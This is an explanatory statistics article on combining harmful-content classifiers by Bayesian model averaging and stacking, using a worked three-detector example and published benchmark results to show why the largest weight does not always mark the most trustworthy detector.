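# Bayesian stacking of harmful-content classifiers and what the weights reveal

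## Detector scores, labels and weights

Bayesian stacking is a method for combining the predictions of several models into one. Each model outputs a probability, the method assigns each model a weight, and the combined prediction is the weighted average. Statisticians developed stacking and an older, related method, Bayesian model averaging, largely for forecasting, where several models predict the same storm or epidemic. A platform or AI developer that runs several imperfect programs for detecting harmful content also needs to combine their probabilities into one for each post or prompt.

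The detector with the largest weight is sometimes the one that most deserves trust, but ranking detectors by weight can also be badly wrong, as a small example with three detectors shows.

### What detectors are and why operators run several

A harmful-content detector takes a piece of text, and sometimes an image, and returns either a probability that the item is harmful or a yes/no verdict. Some detectors, called guard models, are language models fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of harmful and harmless content. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model with three billion parameters. The operator supplies a yes/no question, for instance whether a message promotes violence, and the model computes a raw score z for each of the words "yes" and "no". The probability of harm is then exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)). If z_yes is 2 higher than z_no, the probability is 0.88. The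 default threshold for a harmful verdict is 0.5.

Moderation services, such as Amazon Comprehend or OpenAI's moderation endpoint, do similar work over the internet and show the customer only the output. The remaining kind of detector is a general language model instructed to act as a judge. In *BELLS-O*, an independent test of 33 detectors, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) gave every general model a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. In a side trial, a longer, policy-style instruction raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 93.9% to 86.1%. Changing either the model or its instruction therefore makes a new detector.

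A weighted average needs probabilities, but many detectors do not supply them. Of the eleven guard models that *Shieldstral* tabulates, three return a score and eight return a label. An operator can sometimes recover a probability from the model's raw word scores. If a closed service returns only verdicts, the operator can instead estimate how often each verdict has been right.

One reason to run several detectors is that "harmful" has no single meaning. A discussion of attack techniques may be ordinary on a tool for security researchers and out of place on a service for children. Detectors also use different categories. When *LionGuard 2* (2025) mapped the categories of BeaverTails, another guardrail, on to its own, misinformation had no counterpart. Some newer detectors take the operator's written policy as part of their input. OpenAI announced one such model in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*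 (2025) and added policies for it aimed at teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the policy-based model. OpenAI itself uses smaller, faster classifiers to screen content before running the slower model on any of it.

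Detectors differ greatly in speed and in the languages they cover. Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who work for a guardrail vendor, report in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) that Azure's moderation service took about 0.07 seconds per item, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step, took about 8 seconds. *FanarGuard* (2025), which presents a filter for Arabic, lists ShieldGemma as English-only, Llama Guard 3 as covering eight languages and PolyGuard as covering 17.

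Detectors also have blind spots. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request seeks help with misrepresentation, but a general-purpose guard model may well let it through. Waibl and colleagues found two detectors with opposite blind spots. In a single run, a moderation service that they list as analyze-text caught 90% of hate speech but 7% of requests for help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.2 caught 64% of the hate speech and 99.8% of the cyberattack requests.

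Finally, a detector can be discontinued. Perspective, a free service for scoring toxic comments, closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that several research fields had come to depend on this one proprietary tool as their de facto standard for measuring toxicity.

### Labels, errors and scores

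The *label* of an item is the judgement, harmful or harmless, that is treated as correct. Labels come from people or from other models, often by vote. Choi and colleagues kept a training item only if at least two of three language models put it in the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialised items they had generated. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline content. Both choices give cleaner labels, but a live platform receives ambiguous items too, so a detector probably scores higher on such a set than it would on the platform.

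To estimate weights, an operator needs a *labelled set* of items that were not used to train the detectors. Such a set can favour one detector by accident. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful items, some of which a related Mistral model had written. After the researchers paraphrased those items, its detection rate fell to 94%, while no other detector's score changed materially. Weights estimated on the first version would have been biased towards the small Mistral model.

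A *miss* is a harmful item that a detector passes, and a *false alarm* is a harmless item that it flags. In BELLS-O, Llama Guard 4 missed 29.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. The share of its flags that are correct also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful. The test had 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, so the base rate was 79%, and about 99% of Llama Guard 4's flags were correct. On a platform where 1% of items are harmful, about 26% of its flags would be correct if its miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

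The *log score* distinguishes a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.99, whereas counts of misses and false alarms do not. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a detector gave to the true label, averaged over items, and higher is better. A probability of 0.9 on the true label scores −0.105, and 0.3 scores −1.204. Some papers flip the sign, including *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025), which also points out that a detector incurs an infinite penalty if it gives the true label a probability of zero. A single such item makes the average infinite too.

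The log score is attractive because it rewards only accurate probabilities. Suppose that 70% of a group of items are harmful and a detector cannot tell them apart. Scoring every item 0.7 gives an average log score of −0.611, while an exaggerated 0.9 gives −0.765, and every other value also does worse than 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) defines the term in general form.

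A detector is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are harmful. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies to guard models. Verdicts are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct verdicts, weighted by bin size. If half of a detector's verdicts have a confidence of 0.9 but only 80% of them are correct, and confidence matches accuracy in the other half, the error is 0.05. A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for telling harmful items from harmless ones, as when it scores every item 0.01 on a platform where 1% of items are harmful.

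A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, with weights that are not negative and sum to one:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

If two detectors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and each has a weight of one half, the pooled probability is 0.6. Bayesian model averaging and stacking both produce linear pools like this one and differ only in how they set the weights.

Other rules multiply evidence together instead of averaging it. They usually assume *conditional independence given the label*, which means that among items with the same label, one detector's output carries no information about another's. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful items, 1% of harmful items get past both under conditional independence, but 10% do if the detectors miss exactly the same items. Any two useful detectors agree more often than chance across all items because both respond to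 harm, so the assumption concerns only whether their outputs are still related among items with the same label. An operator can check this on any labelled set that both detectors have scored.

### A running example

Imagine a stream of items in which half use explicit wording, such as slurs and open threats, and half use coded wording. Harmful and harmless items are equally common in each half. Three detectors score every item:

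| Detector | Probability on the true label, explicit items | Probability on the true label, coded items | Log score | Correct verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.655 | half |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.655 | half |
| C | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.545 | all |

A gives a harmful explicit item a 0.9 probability of harm and a harmless explicit item 0.1. On coded items A favors the wrong label, giving a harmful item 0.3 and a harmless one 0.7. A's log score is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.3, which is −0.655, and B's is the same by symmetry. C gives the true label a probability of 0.58 on every item, so its log score is log 0.58, or −0.545. A's average probability on the true label is 0.6, slightly above C's 0.58, but A still scores worse because, on the log scale, 0.3 is further below 0.58 than 0.9 is above it.

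A and B are also about as far from conditionally independent as two detectors can be. Each is wrong on half the items, so if they were independent, both would be wrong on a quarter of the items, but they are never wrong together.

Commercial moderation services have also shown A's weakness on coded wording. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of five such services on four datasets. On Civil Comments, which contains long and mostly explicit comments, Amazon Comprehend missed 8.1% of hateful items and Perspective missed 20.9%. On ToxiGen, which contains machine-written and largely implicit hate speech, they missed 51.9% and 75.4%. The other three services also missed more on ToxiGen. All five resemble A to some degree and none resembles B, which suggests that a detector like B would be harder for an operator to find. However, detectors can have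 opposite strengths across harm categories, as analyze-text and GPT-5.2 do.

Part of the problem in that audit may be the thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful items at the threshold in use, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Converting scores to verdicts discarded information, which is a practical reason to combine scores rather than verdicts when a detector provides them.

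None of the three detectors in the example is calibrated. Every item to which C gives a 0.58 probability of harm, for instance, is harmful. An operator who noticed this could relabel 0.58 as near-certainty and have an almost perfect detector, and could correct A and B in the same way. This makes the example artificial, since real scores are much noisier, but it still shows how weights behave when the operator uses each detector's probabilities without recalibrating them.

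### Three meanings of trust

If the detector to trust is the one that is most accurate alone, it is C, by both log score and number of correct verdicts. C is the best choice for an operator with the budget for only one detector. Given enough labelled items, Bayesian model averaging also puts nearly all its weight on C.

The question may instead be which detector adds most to the others. A linear pool of A and B in equal parts gives the true label 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 on every item, explicit or coded. Its log score is −0.511, better than C's, and its verdicts are also all correct. Mixing in any amount of C pulls the 0.6 towards 0.58. That small difference is enough for stacking to give A and B half the weight each and C none, even though C is the best detector in the table and A and B are each wrong half the time.

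Epidemic forecasters have found the same gap between a model's performance alone and its contribution to a group. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) notes that models are usually ranked individually, and proposes a measure of each model's importance to the combined forecast, which depends on the model's own accuracy and its interactions with the other models. *modelimportance* (2026), which implements this idea in software, also cautions that a model that performs well alone may not contribute much. A detector's contribution therefore depends on which other detectors are available. If B went out of service, C would become valuable to an operator who still had A.

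The third possible meaning is *which detector to believe on this item*. That is A for an explicit post and B for a coded one. It is never C, although C is the most accurate alone. An operator who could recognise the wording and switch between A and B would assign a probability of 0.9 to the true label every time, for a log score of −0.105. No fixed set of weights scores close to this, because the same weights have to apply to both halves of the stream. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) tries to achieve this gain by training a neural network to assign a separate weight to each prediction, on the grounds that more accurate predictions should count for more. But the operator must then learn when each detector is reliable as well as how reliable it is overall, and a labelled set large enough to estimate three weights may be much too small for that.

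## Bayesian model averaging and its weights

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) assumes that exactly one of the candidate models generated the data. It weights each model by the probability that it was the one that did so, given the data so far. The usual tutorial is *Bayesian model averaging* by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999). Weather forecasters use the same name for a related method that fits its weights differently.

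### From Bayes' theorem to a weight

For detectors, the hypothesis M_k is that every label came from the toss of a biased coin, whose chance of landing "harmful" was the probability that detector k gave the item. Write y for the n labels in the labelled set. Bayes' theorem gives detector k the weight

w_k = p(M_k) p(y | M_k) / [p(M₁) p(y | M₁) + … + p(M_K) p(y | M_K)]

Here p(M_k) is the prior probability, the operator's degree of belief in M_k before seeing the labels. The other factor, p(y | M_k), is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed labels if M_k is true. Dividing by the sum over all K detectors makes the weights add to one.

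Most statistical models have unknown parameters θ, such as the slope of a regression line. Their marginal likelihood is an average over the values that θ might take, weighted by a second prior inside the model:

p(y | M_k) = ∫ p(y | θ, M_k) p(θ | M_k) dθ

A detector that has finished training has no parameters left to estimate, so the integral disappears. If the labels are independent of one another given the items, the marginal likelihood is just the product of the probabilities that the detector gave to the true labels. The logarithm of that product is the summed log score, or n times the average log score S_k, so

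w_k ∝ p(M_k) exp(n S_k)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Grünwald and de Heide (2018), in *Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"*, point out that a similar reading holds for models that are still learning. There the summed log score comes from predicting each observation on the basis of the earlier ones.

In the running example, suppose that the three detectors have equal priors and that the labelled set has as many explicit items as coded ones. Each explicit item multiplies A's weight relative to C's by 0.9/0.58, or 1.55. Each coded item multiplies it by 0.3/0.58, or 0.52. A pair with one of each therefore multiplies it by 0.80, and these factors compound:

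| Labelled items | A's weight relative to C's | Weights of A, B and C | Log score of the BMA pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.522 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.531 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.004, 0.004, 0.992 | −0.544 |
| 200 | 3 in 10 billion | nearly 0, nearly 0, nearly 1 | −0.545 |

With 50 items, BMA already puts nearly all the weight on C, and changing the prior over detectors does little to prevent this. To give A and C equal weight, an operator would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of A with 50 items, and about 3.5 billion to 1 with 200.

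The formula gives a weight of zero to any detector that assigns even one true label a probability of zero, however well the detector does on everything else. It also counts every item as separate evidence. If the 200 items were 50 posts in four paraphrases each, A's relative weight would still fall from 0.004 to 3 in 10 billion, although the paraphrases might add almost no information.

### When no detector is the true model

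Whether it makes sense to pick one model depends on whether the true model is among the candidates. In the *M-closed* case, one candidate is the process that generated the data, although nobody knows which, while in the *M-open* case, none is. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, also distinguish an "M-complete" case, in which a true model exists outside the candidates but the analyst prefers to work with the candidates. BMA behaves the same way there as in the M-open case, so the distinction matters little here.

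Harmful-content detection is almost certainly M-open. For a detector to be the true model, its probabilities would have to be exactly right given everything an item contains. It would have to be calibrated and miss no clue that another detector could use. In the running example, C cannot be the true model because it is not calibrated.

Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, use "M-open" more strictly, for data with no stable generating process, and give much streaming data as an example. A platform whose users keep inventing new code words may be close to this. The best detector could then change from month to month, and even a very large labelled set would describe only past content.

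With a stable process, BMA in the M-open case settles on the candidate closest to the truth in *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If g(y) is the true probability of label y for an item and f(y) is the detector's, the divergence is

KL(g, f) = Σ g(y) log [g(y) / f(y)]

summed over the two labels and averaged over items. It is zero if the detector's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives the expected value of log g(y) minus the expected value of log f(y). The first part is the same for every detector, and the second is the detector's expected log score. The detector with the smallest divergence is therefore the one with the highest expected log score.

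As the labelled set grows, each detector's average log score approaches its expected value, so the gap between the best detector and any other approaches a fixed positive number. BMA multiplies that gap by n and exponentiates it, which drives the other detector's relative weight to zero. In the example, the true label is certain given the item, so the first part of the divergence is zero and the divergence is the log score with its sign reversed, which is 0.545 for C and 0.655 for each of A and B. The equal pool of A and B is closer to the truth, at 0.511, but BMA cannot converge to it because it is not one of the candidates.

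### Minka's argument

Minka (2002) argues in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that this behaviour is a fault only if one misunderstands the method's purpose. Minka was responding to a benchmark comparison in which BMA had done worse than other ways of combining models. According to Minka, BMA is "soft model selection", in which the weights represent uncertainty about which single model generated all the data, and this uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. A weight of 0.2 on A after ten items therefore means that A might still turn out to be the right model, not that A should make up a fifth of the final mixture.

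Minka illustrates the difference with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the first class if it lies inside at least two of them, and to the second class otherwise. Each circle also serves as a classifier that assigns the points inside it to the first class. An equal vote of the three classifiers is always right. BMA instead shifts its weight to the topmost circle, which has a slightly lower error rate than the others, and its accuracy on test data falls as the training set grows.

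In the running example, the pool's log score also falls as labels accumulate. BMA correctly uses the labels to identify the best single detector, but in doing so it discards the mixture that had been improving the score.

Minka proposes keeping BMA but applying it to a larger set of hypotheses that includes every linear combination of the original models. On the circle problem, this converges to the equal vote. For detectors, each possible set of pooling weights, including the equal mixture of A and B, would become a hypothesis with its own posterior probability.

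Yao and colleagues note that in the M-closed case, BMA gives the best predictions on average if the true model and its parameters are drawn from the priors. An operator with one labelled set and a few commercial detectors has no reason to think this condition holds.

### Priors inside the models, and duplicates

The priors that matter most are often those on the parameters θ within each model. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter with a normal prior, centred at 0 with scale 10, whose estimate will probably lie between −1 and 1. That prior is already almost flat over the plausible range, so widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate. But it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the whole prior, and a wider prior puts more probability on values that fit badly.

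BMA can weight models poorly even when the true model is among the candidates. Yao and colleagues simulated data from a regression on 15 variables and compared 15 nested models, of which the largest was correct. With large samples, almost every method put all its weight on the correct model, but BMA did not, which they attribute to the parameter priors.

Trained detectors with fixed outputs avoid the problem because they have no θ. The problem returns if the operator recalibrates them inside the model comparison, for example by fitting a slope and an intercept to each detector's scores. The BMA weight of a recalibrated detector against an unadjusted one would then depend partly on the width of the operator's prior on the slope. The operator can avoid this by fitting the corrections on separate data first and then fixing them.

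Duplicates are a problem for fixed models too. In another simulation, Yao and colleagues drew data from N(3.4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates were N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). None of these is the true distribution, so the problem was M-open. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 for N(3, 1) and 0.18 for N(4, 1), and BMA's weight on N(3, 1) approaches 1 as the sample grows. Yao and colleagues then held the sample at 15 observations and added extra copies of N(4, 1). With equal priors, one extra copy doubles its prior mass and so doubles its posterior weight relative to the others. The BMA predictions kept getting worse as copies were added. The stacking predictions, whose weights are chosen jointly to give the best combined score, stayed the same apart from numerical noise.

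If the 15 observations have a mean of 3.4, the data favour N(3, 1) over N(4, 1) by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, so five copies of N(4, 1) together outweigh it. This factor grows exponentially with the number of observations and eventually exceeds any fixed number of copies, so duplicates do most harm when the labelled set is small or the candidates are close in quality. In the running example, with 50 items, it would take about 240 copies of A to match C.

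An operator could easily end up with near-duplicates, such as several guard models fine-tuned from one base model on similar data. Yao and colleagues mention "dilution" priors, which give less weight to models that resemble one another. An operator could approximate these by giving each base model one share of the prior and dividing it among the detectors built on that model, but someone still has to decide which detectors count as similar.

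### Overconfident weights

So far C has been clearly ahead. When two candidates are about equally wrong, BMA usually does not split the weight between them. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this after biologists noticed implausibly high probabilities for evolutionary trees. Their simplest case is a fair coin and two models, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. Neither model has parameters to estimate, so the case closely matches trained detectors.

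Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. In 1,000 tosses, a surplus of 30 either way is ordinary, yet it favours one model by a factor of about 190,000. Yang and Zhu calculate that only 27% of datasets of this size give a posterior probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and only 0.9% do with a million tosses. Almost every large dataset therefore gives one of two equally false models a posterior probability close to 1, and which model that is depends on chance.

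A and B are related in exactly this way if C is unavailable. Each explicit item multiplies the odds of A over B by 3, and each coded item divides them by 3. If a labelled set has 106 explicit items and 94 coded ones, which could easily happen by chance when the stream is half explicit and half coded, A gets about 530,000 times the weight of B. In about 72% of random labelled sets of 200 items, one of the two detectors gets a weight above 0.99. An operator who took that weight as a measure of trust would discard the other detector and lose the gain from mixing the two.

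Making one model slightly better does not quickly fix this problem. Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 model with a 0.42 model, which is less wrong than the 0.6 model, so its posterior probability must eventually approach 1. After 1,000 tosses, however, the 0.6 model still had a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The effect depends on the two models erring in opposite directions. When they compared 0.4 with 0.42, the posterior came to favor the better model without such reversals.

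Minka gives the example of two classifiers with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, and says that BMA will eventually put all its weight on the second. If the two make their errors independently and each gives its own verdict a probability of 0.8, it would take roughly 130 million labelled items for the better classifier to be ahead in 98% of labelled sets. With far fewer items, BMA would already put nearly all its weight on one of them, possibly the worse one.

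*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) treats a related coin problem as a difficulty for Bayesian accounts of scientific evidence. Its two models are broader, as one covers every bias towards heads and the other every bias towards tails. If the coin is fair, then even with unlimited data the posterior probability of the first model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 in a tenth of cases. The posterior distribution for the coin's bias still concentrates on one half. The problem arises from forcing a choice between two models that both exclude a fair coin. Choosing between A and B is similarly restrictive, whereas a weight that can vary continuously between them allows for the equal mix.

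Real analyses show the same instability. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a widely used model of the economy and eight variants of it. The original analysis had given one variant a probability of 0.99. They bootstrapped the original data, resampling it with replacement to create 1,000 alternative datasets. In 35% of these datasets, some model had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same model, and five different models passed that level in at least one dataset. They found a similar problem in a brain-imaging study of 25 people. The published probability for one hypothesis was 1.00, but a non-negligible share of the resampled datasets conclusively supported a rival.

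For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues showed analytically that such swings are larger when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, are flexible in different ways, or understate the variability of the data. Trained detectors are not flexible in this sense, but the first condition describes detectors with opposite blind spots, which an operator has most reason to combine. The operator can run the same bootstrap check with little computation, since the detectors' scores are already on file and only the weights need recomputing.

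### Pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+

*Pseudo-BMA* replaces the marginal likelihood with a measure of predictive accuracy. For each observation, the analyst fits the model to all the others and records the log of the probability that it gives to the one left out. The sum over observations goes into the exponential:

w_k ∝ exp[Σ log p(y_i | y_−i, M_k)]

where y_−i means all the observations except the i-th. This makes the weights much less sensitive to the priors inside the models. For detectors whose training is finished, leaving an item out changes nothing, so pseudo-BMA gives the same weights as BMA with equal priors.

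*Pseudo-BMA+*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, also accounts for the labelled set being only a sample. It uses the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which gives the n labelled items random positive weights that sum to one, drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. The analyst calculates each detector's weighted average log score, multiplies it by n, exponentiates, and normalises to get one set of detector weights. The final weights are the average over many such draws. In the N(3.4, 1) example, where there is nothing to fit, plain pseudo-BMA coincides with BMA. Yao and colleagues write that pseudo-BMA+ does too, but by their own formula it does not, because the random reweighting still pulls the weights away from 0 and 1.

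Pseudo-BMA+ and BMA give very different weights in the running example. With 50 evenly split items, pseudo-BMA+ gives A and B about 0.10 each and C about 0.80, whereas BMA gives C 0.992. If only A and B are available and the set has 106 explicit and 94 coded items, pseudo-BMA+ gives A about 0.80 and B about 0.20, whereas the ratio under BMA is 530,000 to 1. The pseudo-BMA+ pool of A and B scores −0.558 on the stream, which is much better than A alone but worse than the equal mix.

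Pseudo-BMA+ is only a partial repair because it still scores each detector separately. With 200 evenly split items, the weights of A and B fall to about 0.003 each, and C gets the rest. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, observes that every method that exponentiates a separate score for each model tends to concentrate on the best single model as data grow, even where a mixture would predict better. Pseudo-BMA+ softens the exponential step but never scores a mixture.

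Scoring models separately also doesn't solve the duplicates problem. A guide from Stan, a statistical software project, compares four regressions on data from 17 primate species. The best model gets a weight of 0.96 under pseudo-BMA and 0.86 under pseudo-BMA+. A close relative of pseudo-BMA also gives it 0.96, but only 0.847 when the list contains ten copies of a weak model instead of one. Stacking gives it about 0.99 in both cases.

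Grünwald and de Heide favour a different repair, SafeBMA, which raises each likelihood to a power below 1 that the analyst chooses from the data. In their M-open regression example, with 50 observations and models of up to 30 polynomial terms, ordinary BMA overfitted badly and stacking overfitted more mildly, while SafeBMA did well. The overfitting came from mixing poor parameter values within each model, which cannot happen in a detector with no parameters left to fit. For such detectors, a power of 0.1 would only make 200 labels count as 20. The ratio of A's weight to C's would be 0.11 instead of 3 in 10 billion, but if the power stayed fixed, the ratio would still go to zero as labels accumulated.

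In Yao and colleagues' simulated M-open regressions, pseudo-BMA+ did better than plain pseudo-BMA but worse than stacking. They recommend pseudo-BMA+ as an approximation when stacking would take too much computation. Computation is rarely a concern for an operator who already has every detector's scores on the labelled set.

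## Stacking and how its weights are found

Stacking scores the mixture itself, unlike BMA and its relatives. It chooses the weights whose pooled probabilities score best on items the detectors were not trained on.

### From point predictions to probabilities

David Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992 as a way to combine several models by feeding their predictions into another model. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2024) describes how Leo Breiman made it practical four years later. Breiman combined the predictions in a weighted sum and chose the weights by cross-validation, which tests each model on data left out of its fitting. Because the models all aimed at the same target, their predictions were highly correlated, and unrestricted weights often overfitted. Breiman first limited the sum of the squared weights, then settled on forbidding negative weights,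 which seemed to work best. In Breiman's experiments, the stack had a lower squared error than the best single model, and the weights added up to about one even though he didn't require them to.

Breiman used stacking to combine point predictions, such as a single figure for tomorrow's temperature. Clyde and Iversen interpreted stacking in Bayesian terms in 2013, for the M-open case, according to Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*. Yao and colleagues then replaced squared error with any proper scoring rule, which let them stack whole predictive distributions.

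Their example with data from N(3.4, 1) shows why this matters. A mixture of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) can have a mean of 3.4, but so can a mixture of N(1, 1) and N(8, 1), which has two humps far from most of the data. Squared error is the same for both because it depends only on the mean. The log score is much better for the first mixture.

For a yes/no label, the difference is much smaller. If harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0, the mean is the probability of harm, which determines the whole distribution. The operator then chooses only between two scoring rules, squared error and the log score. In the running example, both rules give the same weights. The mean squared error is 0.25 for A, 0.176 for C and 0.16 for the equal pool of A and B.

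### The objective

Let p_ik be the probability that detector k gave to the true label of item i. Stacking chooses the weights that maximise

S(w) = (1/n) Σ_i log(w₁p_i1 + w₂p_i2 + … + w_K p_iK)

subject to the weights being non-negative and adding up to one. This is just the log score of the linear pool. The function is concave in the weights, so it has no lower peaks on which an uphill search could get stuck.

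For trained detectors, S(w) is also the average log-likelihood of a mixture model. For each item, this model picks detector k with probability w_k, then draws the label using that detector's predicted probability. BMA instead assumes that one detector produced every label. Neither model is literally true, but the mixture allows A to account for the explicit items and B for the coded ones.

### Leave-one-out prediction and frozen detectors

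If the models were fitted to the same data used to set the weights, the most flexible model would look better than it is. Yao and colleagues therefore take p_ik from *leave-one-out* predictions, which pseudo-BMA also uses. Computing these exactly requires fitting each model n times, so they use an approximation that fits each model only once.

The approximation starts with a sample of parameter values θ_s from the model's posterior distribution given all the data. Values that fit observation i well are over-represented in the sample because the posterior was fitted to data that included observation i. Giving each value a weight of 1/p(y_i | θ_s) corrects for this. If the sample contains only two values, and observation i has a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other, the plain average is 0.5. The weights are 1.25 and 5, and the weighted average is 0.32, which is lower because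 the weights remove the effect of observation i on the sample.

A few parameter values that fit observation i very badly can dominate this average. *Pareto-smoothed importance sampling* reduces their influence by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for long tails, to the largest 20% of the weights and replacing those weights with smoothed values. If the fitted distribution's shape parameter exceeds 0.7 for an observation, the analyst should refit the model without that observation. In Stan's guide, a regression predicts the number of tools in ten island societies. The shape parameter exceeded the limit for two of them, and the software refitted the model twice.

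Frozen detectors, whose training is finished, need none of this if the labelled set shares no items with any detector's training data. In that case, p_ik is the detector's stored score.

Public benchmarks often fail this condition. Hu (2026) compared ten moderation models in *Safety-Flag*, noting that the guards WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data overlapping the benchmarks of the same names and reporting those results separately. In the running example, suppose that a fifth of the labelled items had been in A's training data and that A gave their true labels a probability of 0.99. Stacking would then give A a weight of 0.63 and B a weight of 0.37. The pool's log score on new content would fall only slightly, from −0.511 to −0.519, but the weights would make A look like the clearly better detector, even though the two are equally good.

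### Finding the weights step by step

A simple algorithm finds the weights by repeated multiplication. Write P_i for the pool's current probability on the true label of item i. Each step applies

w_k ← w_k × (1/n) Σ_i (p_ik / P_i)

to every detector at once. A detector gains weight if, on average, the ratio of its probability on the true label to the pool's is above 1. The product w_k p_ik / P_i is detector k's share of the pool's probability on item i, so the new weight is the detector's average share. The shares on each item add up to one, and so do the new weights.

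In the running example, equal weights give a pool probability of (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.58)/3 = 0.593 on every item. A's ratio is 0.9/0.593 on explicit items and 0.3/0.593 on coded ones, for an average of 1.011. B's average is the same, and C's is 0.58/0.593, or 0.978. The first step moves the weights from 0.333 each to 0.337 for A and B and 0.326 for C.

| Steps | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Log score of the pool |
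|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.522 |
| 1 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.326 | −0.522 |
| 10 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.263 | −0.520 |
| 50 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.084 | −0.514 |
| 100 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.017 | −0.511 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.511 |

This is a case of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting mixtures. By Jensen's inequality, each step raises the log score by at least Σ w′_k log(w′_k / w_k), where w′ are the new weights and w the old ones. This sum is the KL divergence between the two sets of weights, which is never negative, so no step can lower the score.

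The algorithm can be slow. C's weight takes 116 steps to fall below 0.01, because each step multiplies the odds of C against the other two by 0.58/0.6, or about 0.97. An operator who stopped after ten steps would have a nearly optimal pool but would report a weight of 0.26 for C, whose optimal weight is zero. Every starting weight must be positive, because a weight that starts at zero stays there. Yao and colleagues instead use a general-purpose optimiser and start it from the pseudo-BMA+ weights.

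### Why the best single detector gets nothing

The ratios also show when the search is finished. Moving a small amount of weight ε from the pool as a whole to detector k changes the log score by about ε(r_k − 1), where r_k is the detector's average ratio. At the best weights, no such move can help, so no ratio exceeds 1. The average of the ratios, weighted by the detectors' own weights, is always exactly 1. If none exceeds 1, every detector with a positive weight must therefore have a ratio of exactly 1. The condition for the best weights is

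r_k = 1 if w_k > 0, and r_k ≤ 1 if w_k = 0

The equal pool of A and B gives every true label a probability of 0.6. A's ratio is 1.5 on explicit items and 0.5 on coded ones, for an average of 1, and B's average is also 1. C's ratio is 0.58/0.6 = 0.967 on every item. Adding C would lower the score, so stacking gives it a weight of zero.

BMA compares C with A and B separately, and C has a better log score than either. Stacking instead compares C with the pool of A and B, so C's advantage over each one alone doesn't count. C is slightly worse than that pool on every item.

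The weights are very sensitive to C's quality. If C gave the true label a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.58, its weight would still be zero. At 0.61 it would get all the weight, because A's and B's ratios to C would each average 0.6/0.61, which is below 1. Yet the pool's probability on the true label would rise only from 0.60 to 0.61.

If B is withdrawn, the best weights become 0.13 for A and 0.87 for C, although C itself has not changed.

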